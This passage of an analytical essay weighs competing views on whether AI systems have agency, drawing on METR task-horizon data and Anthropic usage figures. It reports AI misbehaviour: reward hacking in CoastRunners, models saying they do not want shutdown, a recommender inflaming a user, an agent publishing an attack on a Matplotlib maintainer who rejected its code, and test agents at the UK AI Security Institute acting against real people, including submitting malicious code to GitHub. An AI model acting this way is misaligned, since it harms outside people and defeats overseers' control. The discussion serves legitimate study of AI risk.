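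Recommendation systems are a better example, because here the harm depends on long-term planning. Suppose a woman clicks on 5 of every 10 cooking videos she sees. At first she clicks on 2 of every 10 angry political videos, but after a month of watching them she has changed enough to click on 8. If she sees ten videos a month, a year of cooking produces 60 clicks, while a year of politics produces 90 (2 in the first month and 8 in each of the other 11). A system trained to get as many clicks as possible today will show her cooking, but one trained to maximise clicks over the year will show her politics if it can learn the pattern. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting to make her angrier, or even knowing that the system is doing so. Meta, YouTube and Spotify were using reinforcement learning in their recommendations by 2023, but Chan and colleagues say that researchers still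 had no practical way to measure such effects on real users.

Another harm is that people could lose collective control. A government might hand over a function such as tax policy in one step, but Chan and colleagues think control could also be lost gradually, because each organisation gains by delegating a little more and bears only a small part of the risk. Even if a system's decisions were good, citizens might not be able to find out why it had made a long series of them. Chan and colleagues cite the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that political authority isn't legitimate when its subjects can't know the reasons for its decisions.

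Power might instead concentrate in the "coding elite", the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade's term for the developers, executives, investors and professors who control important algorithms. Large companies can best afford to train the most capable systems, and more agentic systems would let these companies take over more of society's work.

Whether power concentrates in this way or ends up under nobody's control depends largely on how well the owners control their systems. Critics have warned about concentration for years. But if AI is only a tool, its power always belongs to whoever uses it, and it makes little sense to worry that nobody is in control. This seems to me the best reason for having a concept of AI agency. A government that fears concentration will want to restrain the owners, but that won't be enough if the owners can't control their systems.

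Finally, a system may reach its goal in a way that nobody intended. Researchers trained a system to get a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, expecting that this would require racing well. Instead, it left the course and circled, collecting points without finishing the race. This is called reward hacking. An airline's refund agent could do something similar if the airline measures success by how many claims the agent clears, because a wrongful rejection would count as much as a correct payment.

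Chan and colleagues also discuss goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as getting money. Omohundro's chess robot illustrated the same idea. They cite an experiment by Ethan Perez and co-authors in which more reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to say that it wanted wealth or didn't want to be shut off. Chan and colleagues caution that a model that states a goal may not pursue it.

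### Is growing agency inevitable?

Some critics see forecasts like these as technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. If progress is inevitable, nobody is accountable for it and there is no point in regulating it. Chan and colleagues agree that this belief is dangerous, but reply that someone can campaign to ban a use of AI while studying how to reduce the harm in case the campaign fails. They admit that such research can make the technology look inevitable, and hope that careful framing will prevent this.

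Their own forecast contains a better reply. Most of their reasons for expecting more agentic systems are about people: companies want to automate work, armies fear falling behind their rivals, researchers want prestige, and few laws restrict such systems. Only one reason is mainly technical, which is that larger models sometimes gain abilities that nobody designed. The forecast may be right, but people could change the conditions behind it. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting computing power and requiring a regulator to approve algorithms before release, as the United States does with drugs, and neither proposal would make sense if the outcome were already fixed.

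### "Stochastic Parrots" and the builders

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and the others who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied on the website of DAIR (2023), a research institute Gebru had founded.

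They wrote that human-like language about AI deceives people into imagining a sentient being behind the text, which leads them to trust AI too much and "misattributes agency". They continued, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They also denied that the race to build larger systems was a "preordained path", and described it as a set of decisions companies make for profit.

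Chan and colleagues could agree with almost all of this. "Stochastic Parrots" says people wrongly attribute the agency of a sentient being to AI, and Chan and colleagues don't claim that AI has that kind of agency. Both papers support holding companies accountable and express concern about power concentrating in a few of them.

The two sides differ over whether to prepare for much more capable systems. Bender, Gebru and colleagues call the "powerful digital minds" in the open letter imaginary and a distraction from exploited workers, stolen data and synthetic media. Chan and colleagues cite much of the same research on present harms, including the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper, but think it is also a mistake to understate what AI may soon be able to do.

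This affects what each group would ask of a company. DAIR's statement puts most weight on transparency and would require companies to disclose their training data and model designs. In the refund case, that might have given a useful warning that the labellers' instructions favoured firm verdicts. Disclosure wouldn't have revealed the boarding-pass rule, which didn't exist until the airline started using the agent. To find it, someone had to test the agent on realistic claims or watch it at work. The word "builders" also fits this case badly, because the airline that skipped the trial hadn't built anything, although the statement does include companies that deploy AI elsewhere in the text.

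### Is the dispute about facts or about a word?

Chan and colleagues name Johnson and Verdicchio as an example of the view they oppose, but the two papers describe the machines in very similar terms. Johnson and Verdicchio define AI research as work in which the programmer doesn't fully specify how an artefact reaches its goal, which is close to Chan and colleagues' underspecification and goal-directedness combined. Johnson and Verdicchio's account of machine autonomy is also close to what Chan and colleagues call directness of impact.

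In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that getting past a disagreement about words is progress, because we then find either that we agree or what we really disagree about. One of his methods is to ban the disputed word. Without the word "agency", both sides can say that people don't specify every step an AI system takes, that its behaviour depends on circumstances its designers haven't seen, and that people are responsible for releasing it. Leufer can agree, since he mainly denies that AI acts on its own desires.

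Some disagreements survive the ban:

- Can designers prevent the bad outcomes? Johnson and Verdicchio suggest that Microsoft might have avoided its chatbot's racial slurs by testing or watching it more carefully. Chan and colleagues think prevention is harder than this, because it is difficult to specify the right objective, and a system trained on the right one may still behave differently in a new environment.
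- Would AI become much more capable without a breakthrough? In 2017 Johnson and Verdicchio thought that the machines in alarming scenarios would require a radically different kind of computing. In 2023 Chan and colleagues expected appreciably more agentic systems to come from training larger models with more data, in much the same way as before.
- What does the public hear when experts call a machine an agent?

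These are questions of fact, and how AI agents have behaved since 2023 bears directly on the first two. Whether AI "has agency" is mostly a question about what the word means. If Chan and colleagues had written about "underspecified, goal-directed systems", Johnson and Verdicchio would have had little reason to object to that wording and could have argued about the forecast instead.

One reason to keep the word "agent" is that researchers in reinforcement learning have long used it for the learner. It also makes the comparison with principals and agents easy to draw. The phrase "underspecified, goal-directed systems" would have attracted less attention, and Chan and colleagues wanted to change how people think about control. The disadvantage is that most people already use "agent" to mean something else.

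### Does a narrow sense stay narrow?

Johnson and Verdicchio had already complained that the public mistook machine autonomy for human autonomy. Chan and colleagues state plainly that their paper isn't about moral agency or consciousness, but a passenger who gets a letter from "our AI agent" won't have read that disclaimer and may make the same mistake.

Specialists don't always keep the senses apart either. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, distinguishes "mechanistic" agency, the ability to act on information, from "volitional" agency, the ability to make decisions according to one's own desires. Dai doesn't object to "agent" as technical shorthand, but does object when researchers move from the mechanistic sense to treating AI as a moral agent, which Dai thinks they often do without saying so. One team gave GPT-4 a psychological test of moral development and reported that it scored in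 the range of a graduate student. However, Dai has to infer the researchers' assumptions from their methods, and researchers can compare a model's answers with people's without thinking that the model could deserve blame.

Legal scholars have since taken up Chan and colleagues' definition. Kolt cites it, explicitly sets aside moral agency and legal personhood, and looks for people and companies to hold liable, while also writing that AI agents are "not mere tools, but actors". Gabison and Xian cite Chan and colleagues in support of a remark that AI agents' actions are "more accountable due to increasing agenticness". The remark is ambiguous, and the rest of their discussion is about the liability of providers and principals. But the remark blurs a point that Chan and colleagues had insisted on only two years earlier, that more agency does not make a system more responsible.

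So the public probably won't keep to the word's narrow sense, though how much harm this does is less clear. Hou and colleagues' experiment suggests that readers may misunderstand the word and still blame the same people as before. A writer who wants to be safe can usually avoid it. For example, the passenger can learn what Chan and colleagues want her to know from "The airline's software applied a rule that nobody had given it", which also mentions the airline.

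### Giving up our own agency

Chan and colleagues conclude that if we think AI cannot have agency, we will never accurately recognise when we are giving up our own agency to it. "Agency" changes its meaning during this argument. The AI's agency consists of the four characteristics, while the agency we give up is something like the power to decide how we live and how others govern us. People can give up that power to something that has no agency. A school that starts allocating places by lottery gives up its power to choose its pupils, and we can recognise this without thinking that the lottery is an agent.

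Critics of AI agency also recognise that people can hand decisions to AI and still be responsible for them. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public tenders in order to avoid corruption. Bender thinks that people who see a mind in a chatbot are imagining it, but she argues that if these decisions require judgement, the people who accept the chatbot's output are shirking a duty that voters elected them to perform. She describes accountability in such cases as "harder to trace (though no less present)", which is very close to Chan and colleagues' view.

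Their "never" is therefore too strong, but a critic could still overlook problems other than bias. Bender expects Diella's output to be a random lottery at best and, more likely, to reproduce historical biases. An auditor who took this view would sensibly check the awards for bias. Suppose, though, that officials had told such a system to reduce the average price of contracts, and it had learned to favour bidders who leave out costs and charge for them later. The auditor might find no bias and approve the system.

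She would be more likely to catch this if she worked through the four characteristics. She would ask what the officials had left open, whether awards took effect before a person looked at them, what number the system was minimizing, and how this year's awards affected next year's bids. She could do this and still believe that AI agency is a myth, but she would have to take seriously the possibility that the system was reaching its goal in a way nobody had chosen.

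## The 2025 reply: agency as something people attribute

Chan and colleagues treat agency as something a system can have more or less of. In *Agents Without Agency* (2025), Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle of the University of Warwick answer them by name. They argue that agency is a status people give one another, and sometimes other things, when they deal with them, rather than something inside a system. In their view, something can be an agent to one observer and not to another, and they call the idea that AI's agency is increasing "nonsensical".

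Being married is a status of this kind. A doctor can't tell whether a man is married by examining him, because marriage depends on a ceremony and on how other people and the law treat him afterwards. Marriage also doesn't come in degrees. According to Timaite and Castelle, the treatment that matters for agency is accountability. People treat something as an agent when they praise or blame it, expect reasons from it, and think it has rights and duties.

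They complain that Chan and colleagues list characteristics instead of defining agency, and that papers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI have followed this example. OpenAI's paper replaces "agency" with "agenticness" and presents it as a potentially helpful property of a product.

### Where the idea comes from

The objection to "more" and "less" agency comes from the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". Anthropologists can study, partly through grammar, whom people see as an agent. English uses "the boy" in both "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". Some languages, including Samoan, can mark the boy who throws differently from the boy who falls. A researcher can learn a lot about how Samoans see agents from this difference without measuring anything inside the boy.

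Bruno Latour, who helped develop actor-network theory, extended agency much further. On this theory, anything that makes a difference to what happens is an actor, and Latour's examples include a hammer, a basket and a door closer. In the refund case, both the software and a boarding pass would be actors. This helps someone trace how 1,200 wrong letters came about, because she doesn't assume from the start that only people matter. It doesn't help her find out who should answer for the letters, because a boarding pass can't be held accountable. Timaite and Castelle reject the theory for a similar reason, citing the sociologist Monica Casper's 1994 warning that attributing agency to non-humans can deflect attention from human power and accountability.

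They are closer to Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber (2016), in *Human–machine autonomies*, a chapter about weapons that pick targets and fire without a person deliberating. Suchman and Weber treat agency and autonomy as effects of how people talk about machines and work with them, and they study the whole arrangement of people and machines instead of the weapon alone. In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, Suchman argues that because people can hardly act without their technologies any more, it is urgent to put human deliberation back at the centre of decisions about life and death. She reaches this conclusion even though studying the whole arrangement might seem to spread responsibility so thinly that nobody bears much of it.

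Timaite and Castelle take the term "social licensing" from *The Matrix of AI Agency* (Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski, 2024), which defines agency as a socially granted licence to act. On this approach, researchers should study when people start to treat AI systems as agents instead of asking what agency really is.

### Walking, driving and being driven

To compare definitions of agency, Timaite and Castelle use a grid based on *Distributed Agency* (2017), a book that N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman edited. It has three parts:

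- The unit of analysis is either an individual or a group of people and things that share the agency.
- Flexibility consists of control (being able to determine what behaviour occurs), composition (being able to design that behaviour to achieve something) and anticipation (being able to foresee how others will react).
- Accountability consists of evaluation (others praise or blame the behaviour and ask for reasons), entitlement (a right to behave that way) and obligation (a duty to).

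"Accountability" here includes the right to act, as well as having to explain an outcome and bear the consequences.

Timaite and Castelle illustrate shared agency in a footnote with a person walking, a person driving, and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car. They don't fill in the grid for these cases, but it might look like this:

| | Walking | Driving | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
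| Control | The walker | The driver, using the car | The software, unless the person takes over |
| Composition | The walker | The driver, within the limits of the car's design | The person picks the destination, and the software picks the manoeuvres |
| Anticipation | The walker | The driver | The software, which predicts what a cyclist will do, and the engineers who tested it |
| Evaluation | Others blame the walker for a collision | Others blame the driver, or the manufacturer if the brakes fail | People dispute whether to blame the person or the company |
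| Entitlement | Anyone may walk | The driver has a licence | The company may need a permit |
| Obligation | The walker must look out for others | The driver must obey traffic law and answer for a crash | The company, and perhaps the person, must answer for a crash |

The walker appears in nearly every cell of the first column. In the last column, the software does most of the driving, but it can't hold a permit or appear in court. We would miss this split if we only asked how much agency the car has.

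The refund case has a similar split. The software wrote the boarding-pass rule, the managers had the right to decide claims and the duty to decide them properly, and the reviewer had some control, but only for 36 seconds at a time.

### Definitions since the 1990s

Timaite and Castelle apply the grid to six definitions of software and robot agents published between 1993 and 1997. Interest in such agents was growing, partly because the web had overwhelmed users with information and researchers hoped to build assistants to sort it. All six definitions include control and composition. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes anticipation or any kind of accountability. In his account, an agent that benefits from another agent's actions may be expected to return the favour. The other five treat agency purely as a property of an individual.

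Timaite and Castelle chose a few influential definitions as typical examples, so the grid doesn't show how common each kind was. They conclude that the 1990s concept was incoherent "if we take relational accountability as fundamental to the concept of agency". But an engineer who wants software to sort her email has little reason to include praise and blame in her definition of agency, just as a definition of "engine" can leave out who is liable for speeding. The omission is a mistake only if agency requires accountability, which is the point in dispute.

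Neglecting accountability has still caused problems. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield (2026) says that researchers who build multi-agent systems have engaged little with other fields' work on accountability, and that this is a major obstacle to developing agents that can account for their actions and demand the same of others. As a result, these researchers often rely on an intuitive idea of accountability without defining it.

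Timaite and Castelle discuss experiments on whether today's language models deceive people. In some of these, researchers tell the model in the prompt that it wants to achieve something that requires deception. Timaite and Castelle argue that these researchers already treat the model as an agent with a duty to follow instructions and an ability to anticipate others, so it is no surprise that they find deception. Quanta Magazine made a similar complaint about testers who told a chatbot to reach its goal "at all cost". The criticism is fair for those experiments, but it doesn't apply to behaviour that no prompt asked for.

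They also rely on Kockelman's argument that language models have access to the relations between words but very little to the things those words refer to. They acknowledge that Kockelman was discussing models without external software. The refund agent looks up real bookings and makes real payments, and each result affects what it does next.

### Who gains, and who grants the licence?

If people come to see software as an agent, companies may be able to shift blame onto it. Timaite and Castelle are especially worried about proposals to make AI agents legal persons, which could let corporations avoid liability for what their products do. They call this "agency washing", and they think lawmakers are unlikely to grant agents that status soon. They don't test whether agent language shifts blame, and the experiments on wording only weakly support the idea that such language protects developers.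 But a change in legal status could protect a company even if every customer still blamed it.

They propose instead that society decide openly what an AI system may do and who answers for it. They note that legal scholars have already proposed licences for AI, and that California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate within limits. A licence for the refund agent might let it approve claims of up to $500, require a person to decide the rest, and name the manager who must answer complaints. The regulator could withdraw the licence after a hundred wrongful rejections.

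This proposal combines two kinds of licence. For Anicker and colleagues, a licence is a status that people grant informally by treating something as an agent, while California's permits are legal documents. A regulator could issue permits without any theory of agency, as it does for lifts and fireworks. But the theory helps explain why a permit should cover more than the machine, since the permit has to specify who has the right to act and who must give reasons.

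Timaite and Castelle end with questions for people who use AI agents. Would you praise or blame the agent? Is it really answerable, given that a model's explanation may not match what produced its output? Would you give it a gift and expect one in return? They predicted that if such questions sounded absurd, 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent". But an airline can put an agent in charge of 10,000 claims even if nobody would exchange gifts with it, so adoption is a poor test of agency in their sense. The gift question may also sound less absurd to the ten women with AI companions studied in *A Life of Its Own* (2026), since nearly all of them were in romantic relationships with their companions.

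### The tool view

Margaryan and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak also want to keep attention on the people and companies behind AI, but they argue from the view that agency is a set of capacities that machines lack. Margaryan lists forethought, intentionality, self-regulation and self-reflection. She rejects the idea that AI is a competitor. She also rejects the idea that it is a collaborator, because collaborators need a similar capacity for intentional action or moral responsibility. That leaves AI as a tool, which "should remain firmly under human control".

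Margaryan's advice that AI should remain under human control seems to assume that AI could escape human control. Nobody needs to give the same advice about hammers. If AI could escape, we need a way to describe what it would then be doing, and "tool" isn't much help.

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) gives a more detailed argument. Rehak holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. AI systems get their purposes from outside and behave deterministically, except where developers have deliberately added random numbers. Their outcomes therefore result mainly from design decisions. When a system fails to serve its purpose, its makers and operators adjust it, which Rehak takes as further evidence that it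 is a tool. Calling it an agent diverts attention from the organisations that build, buy and use it.

Like Leufer's argument on AI Myths, parts of this one imply that the airline's clerks are tools too, and clerks might have agency even if everything in their brains were deterministic. Conscious decision and responsibility may better distinguish clerks from software, but they belong to intentional and moral agency, which Chan and colleagues don't claim for AI. Rehak also goes too far in denying that AI systems have any internal representation of a situation. A robot vacuum that stores a map of the living room has one, at least in an ordinary sense.

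The claim about design decisions is hard to test, because Rehak counts random factors and errors among them. On that definition, the boarding-pass rule resulted from a design decision even though no designer had thought of it. Rehak's discussion of autonomy is more informative. It explains that engineers first used "autonomous" for machines that had more flexibility about means but whose goals and rules people still set. Chan and colleagues could accept most of that, and would add only that in cases like the refund agent, people set the goal and the machine produces some of the rules.

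The tool view therefore conflicts with Timaite and Castelle's view as well as with the rebuttal. If agency requires an inner life, no change in how people treat the refund agent could make it an agent. Timaite and Castelle find little agency in current AI, but they accept that custom or law could one day make machines accountable.

### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett offers a way to judge attributions of agency without settling what happens inside the machine. As *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, we can explain a system by its physical make-up (the physical stance), by what its designers built it to do (the design stance), or by its beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). Dennett justifies the intentional stance by how useful it is for predicting behaviour.

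Suppose an auditor wants to know what the refund agent will do with the next claim. From the physical stance, she would have to track electrical charges in thousands of chips, which is hopeless. From the design stance, she can read the harness and learn that the agent will look up the booking and then send a letter, but the harness contains nothing about boarding passes. If she assumes that the agent wants to clear the queue and believes that every valid claim has a boarding pass, she can predict what the letter will say.

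These attributions can be wrong. If the auditor thinks the agent wants to save the airline money, she should expect it to reject expensive claims more often than cheap ones. If it rejects both at the same rate, she has to give up that explanation, even if many passengers believe it.

For a single rule, though, attributing beliefs and desires adds very little, because "It rejects claims without a boarding pass" predicts the same letters in fewer words. The intentional stance becomes more useful when the behaviour changes to fit the circumstances, for example if the bookings database fails and the agent searches old emails for the passes instead. So Dennett's test gives some support to the idea that some systems are more agent-like than others, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the letters. We can predict a chess program's moves well by treating it as a player who wants to win, yet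 nobody holds it morally responsible for them.

### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Abel and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that there is no fact about whether a system has agency until someone chooses a frame of reference. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal and divide it into four conditions, largely following Barandiaran. Each depends on a choice:

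- An agent has a boundary. We could draw it around the refund agent's language model, around the model and its harness, or around both and the employee who clicks "confirm".
- An agent is the source of its own actions. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we don't usually say that the wall acted. But whether a causal analysis finds an agent can depend on which variables the analyst includes.
- An agent has a goal. We can describe any behaviour as goal-directed, even a rock's, if we say that its goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock.
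- An agent adapts. A program that gives a fixed answer to each input is adaptive if we count any change in its answers, but not if we ask whether the rule linking inputs to answers ever changes.

They support the point about goals with a result from reinforcement learning. Researchers can try to work out a system's goal by looking for a reward that its behaviour maximises. But if every action in every situation earns a reward of 0, every course of behaviour earns the same total, so all of them maximise the reward. We therefore can't tell from behaviour alone what a system is pursuing, or whether it is pursuing anything. We need a further principle, such as preferring simple explanations or asking, as Dennett does, whether the description is useful.

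Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. Like Floridi and Sanders's account of levels of abstraction, their argument implies that agency depends partly on the observer, so it might seem to support Timaite and Castelle.

But a claim that depends on a frame can still be right or wrong, regardless of opinion. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 105 km/h relative to the track. Someone who uses the track as the frame and answers "50" is wrong, and we can also ask whether the train is speeding up. Similarly, once people agree on a system's boundary, what counts as its goal and what counts as adapting, they can ask whether this year's version steers towards that goal better than last year's. "Increasing agency" would then make sense, as long as the frame stayed the same.

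A company can benefit from changing where it draws the boundary of the agent. An airline might draw it around the software when explaining why refund claims were wrongly rejected, and around its whole refunds department when telling investors how much money it has saved.

### *The Digital Gorilla*

Timaite and Castelle worry that attributing agency to AI protects the powerful. By contrast, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet argue in *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) that if we count only humans and human institutions as actors, we can't see where decisions about people's lives are now made. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses.

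They don't claim that these systems are conscious or should be legal persons. In their view, people began to treat corporations as actors because it was practical, not because anyone thought a company had a soul. Their test for agency is whether others have to organise their behaviour around a system, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass it. A bank's fraud detection software can pass this test, but a market does not, because it has no clear boundary and produces no decisions of its own.

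One of their examples is an automated system at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that they say flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest this, because the staff they could reach relied on the same opaque outputs. Someone who only asked which official had made each decision might find no one and miss the pattern across claims.

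However, the test is too easy to pass. A traffic light passes it, because it has a clear boundary and produces discrete outputs, and drivers organise their behaviour around it, have to respond to its signals and can't easily bypass it. Yet its power belongs to the city that installed it. A critic of agency talk would say the same about the benefits system, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues come close to agreeing when they write that AI's legitimacy is "entirely derivative". They also admit that calling AI an actor doesn't settle who is accountable, and many of their remedies apply to people, such as duties on whoever deploys a system.

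The actor label is more useful when no institution has chosen the overall result. Suppose five banks buy the same fraud software, and it wrongly flags a woman's irregular wages as money laundering. All five freeze her accounts. Each bank decided to use the software, but none decided to shut her out of banking, and the supplier may not know it has happened. An investigator has to study the software's behaviour across all five banks to see the problem, and still has to go to the supplier and the banks to get it fixed.

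*The Digital Gorilla* and *Agents Without Agency* both start from how people treat AI, but they reach opposite conclusions because they look at different kinds of treatment. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think it is enough for agency that people already reorganise their lives around some AI systems. Timaite and Castelle find little agency because people rarely demand that a system justify itself or bear the consequences. Saying that agency is social doesn't settle which kind of treatment matters.

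### Can an attribution be mistaken?

If agency is only what people attribute, it is hard to see how they could be wrong about it. Timaite and Castelle write that language models "indeed are agents", but only for the researchers who test them for deception. Taken literally, this means those researchers have made no mistake. Yet Timaite and Castelle compare the researchers to witch doctors among the Azande, a people of central Africa, who used divination to uncover hidden intentions. The comparison works as a criticism only if the hidden intentions that the researchers look for might not exist.

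They could reply that a social status doesn't depend on what each observer believes. A woman can wrongly believe that her neighbour is married, because marriage depends on what the couple and the registrar did. In the same way, a company that calls its chatbot an agent would be mistaken if nobody holds the chatbot to account. This reply also explains how Timaite and Castelle can say that there is much talk of agents but "little actual 'agency'" in AI.

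The problem remains even if a whole society makes the attribution. Suppose a country's courts tried the refund agent, listened to its explanation and sentenced it to a month switched off, while the airline's managers went unpunished. The agent would have the status, since people evaluated it and held it to a duty. Timaite and Castelle would presumably object, but they would need a reason other than how people treat the software. The political theorist Sharon Krause suggests one. Nobody holds Hurricane Katrina accountable for the misery it caused in New Orleans, and Krause reserves accountability for things that can respond to ideas about what ought to be done. Whether the refund agent can do that depends on facts about the system, so those facts have to be considered too.

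### What to call behaviour that nobody specified

The boarding-pass rule existed before any passenger, manager or court had heard of it, and it would have been the same rule even if everyone had called the software a tool. So if agency comes only from attribution, we need another word for what the software did.

Timaite and Castelle already have one, "flexibility". Control and composition are capacities, and the grid separates them from praise and blame. Flexibility also seems to come in degrees. They describe current models as "lacking" in it, and a car that can handle only motorways has less of it than one that can also handle a crowded market street. This is most of what Chan and colleagues meant by increasing agency. Even the licence can grow, since a regulator might let the refund agent approve claims of up to $500 this year and $5,000 the next.

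*A Life of Its Own* gives a little evidence that people's attributions of agency respond to something like flexibility. The users had set up their AI companions themselves and understood that code, prompts and default settings govern what the companions do. They still experienced the companions as autonomous, and located that autonomy where the settings left the model a choice. Ten interviews can't establish how common this is, but these users were not simply ignorant of the human decisions behind the machine.

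Relational theories don't have to reject degrees of agency, either. *Behind the Paper*, an author's essay on a 2026 article about how people and AI share agency, describes a framework for examining where delegation begins, how far it extends, who supervises, and who is responsible. The first two questions concern something close to underspecification, and the last two concern something close to Timaite and Castelle's accountability.

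We could reserve the word "agency" for what Timaite and Castelle mean by it and call the rest "flexibility". The refund agent was flexible enough to invent a rule and apply it to thousands of people, but it was not accountable to any of them. Chan and colleagues' four characteristics would cover its flexibility but not its lack of accountability. The grid covers both, and an airline that filled it in before switching the agent on would have had to write a name in the row for obligation.

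## AI agents in use: how far they act without instructions, and who is said to have acted

The rebuttal depends on the factual claim that AI systems are gaining agency in the goal-directed sense. When Chan and colleagues made this claim in 2023, they forecast systems with much more agency than the ones they could cite. Since then, researchers have measured what AI agents can do, and companies have published figures on how people use them. Some agents have also done things to strangers on the internet that nobody told them to do.

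### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known figure is the "time horizon" calculated by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR gives models and skilled people the same software and research tasks, with the same instructions. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person four hours, its horizon is four hours, even if it needs only ten minutes for each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the figure therefore doesn't measure how long an agent can act autonomously. METR also thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it tests know less about each task than someone who does that work every day.

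By early 2026 the test was almost too easy for the models. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its updated set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time, and four reliably. The latest model in Poleg's chart of METR's estimates, *The Task Horizon*, dates from April 2026, and companies have released much stronger models since.

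Nobody can give a precise time horizon for the best current models, but horizons are clearly getting longer. METR estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in the same month as the open letter on pausing AI, had a horizon of only a few minutes.

### How closely do people supervise agents?

People don't necessarily let agents do everything the agents can do. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of Claude Code, its agent for writing software. The median turn, meaning the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop, lasted about 45 seconds. Over several months the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, according to a passage quoted in the newsletter Latent Space.

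METR's figure at the time was about five hours. Anthropic explains that the two numbers measure different things, because METR's measures task difficulty and comes from tests without interruptions or real-world consequences. An agent may also finish in minutes what would take a person hours, and many requests are presumably small.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users had doubled by mid-February and people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. If so, the length of a turn depends a good deal on who is using the agent and for what, which makes it a poor measure of the agent itself.

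Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so some of the extra trust was probably deserved, though people may also have stopped paying attention. These are a company's figures about its own product and its own employees, who know the product unusually well.

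It is harder to say how many agents are in use. The AI Agent Index, which academic researchers compile, describes agent products one by one, so it can't tell us how many copies are running. Registrations can mislead too, since one person can register many agents, as happened on Moltbook. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. (GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code.)

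Here is how these figures relate to Chan and colleagues' four characteristics:

| Figure | What it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Long-term planning, and to some extent underspecification | The tasks are mostly software, and nothing real depends on them |
| Length of a turn | Directness of impact, weakly | An agent can spend a long turn only reading files |
| Interventions per session | Directness of impact and underspecification | People may intervene less because they have stopped checking |
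| Share of projects with agents | None of the four | It shows how common agents are, not how much agency each has |

None of them measures goal-directedness. We might infer it from the time horizon, since a system that lost track of its goal would rarely finish an eight-hour task. A better test would be to change an agent's circumstances and see whether it keeps pursuing the same outcome. The UK's AI Security Institute later did almost exactly this, after one of its own tests went wrong.

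Chan and colleagues' forecast has held up very well on long-term planning, at least in software. The evidence is weaker on directness of impact, because most tasks people delegate in practice are still short.

### The Matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library, maintained by volunteers, for drawing charts in the programming language Python. One of the volunteers, Scott Shambaugh, wrote on his blog that in February 2026 he rejected a change that an AI agent called MJ Rathbun had submitted to make the code faster. The maintainers wanted a human to be responsible for each contribution, and had set this task aside for newcomers to learn from. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's earlier work and published a post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice against AI contributors. It later published an apology.

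The agent's operator eventually came forward, anonymously. By the operator's account, people chose the following:

- The operator set the agent the goal of finding scientific software projects and contributing code to them.
- The operator gave it a GitHub account and a blog, and let it publish without approval.
- A file describing the agent's personality told it to hold strong opinions and not to back down, though the agent could edit this file itself.
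- The operator looked in only occasionally, and answered its messages in a few words.

And nobody instructed the agent to do these things:

- respond to a rejection by writing about the person who had rejected it
- search his past work for material to use against him
- publish the result.

A critic would say that the first list explains most of what happened. If a newspaper owner tells a new reporter to be combative and lets him publish without an editor, we don't need a theory of the reporter's mind to know that the owner should answer for a resulting libel. The critic is right about responsibility. But the operator hadn't heard of Shambaugh's decision when the agent began to write, so "a person attacked a Matplotlib maintainer using software" would be a misleading description, because it suggests a grudge that no person seems to have had.

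The weakness of this case is that the second list depends on the word of an anonymous operator with an obvious reason to play down their part. Moltbook showed how easily people can pass off their own writing as an agent's. If the operator did ask for the post, most of the second list belongs in the first, and the episode was an ordinary case of harassment that the operator blamed on an agent.

### The test at the AI Security Institute

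The other case has much better records. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how dangerous new models could be if an attacker used them. It gives an agent a simulated computer network and asks it to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag.

In July 2026 AISI ran such a challenge 122 times with seven models. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real, public software project on GitHub. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Of these actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

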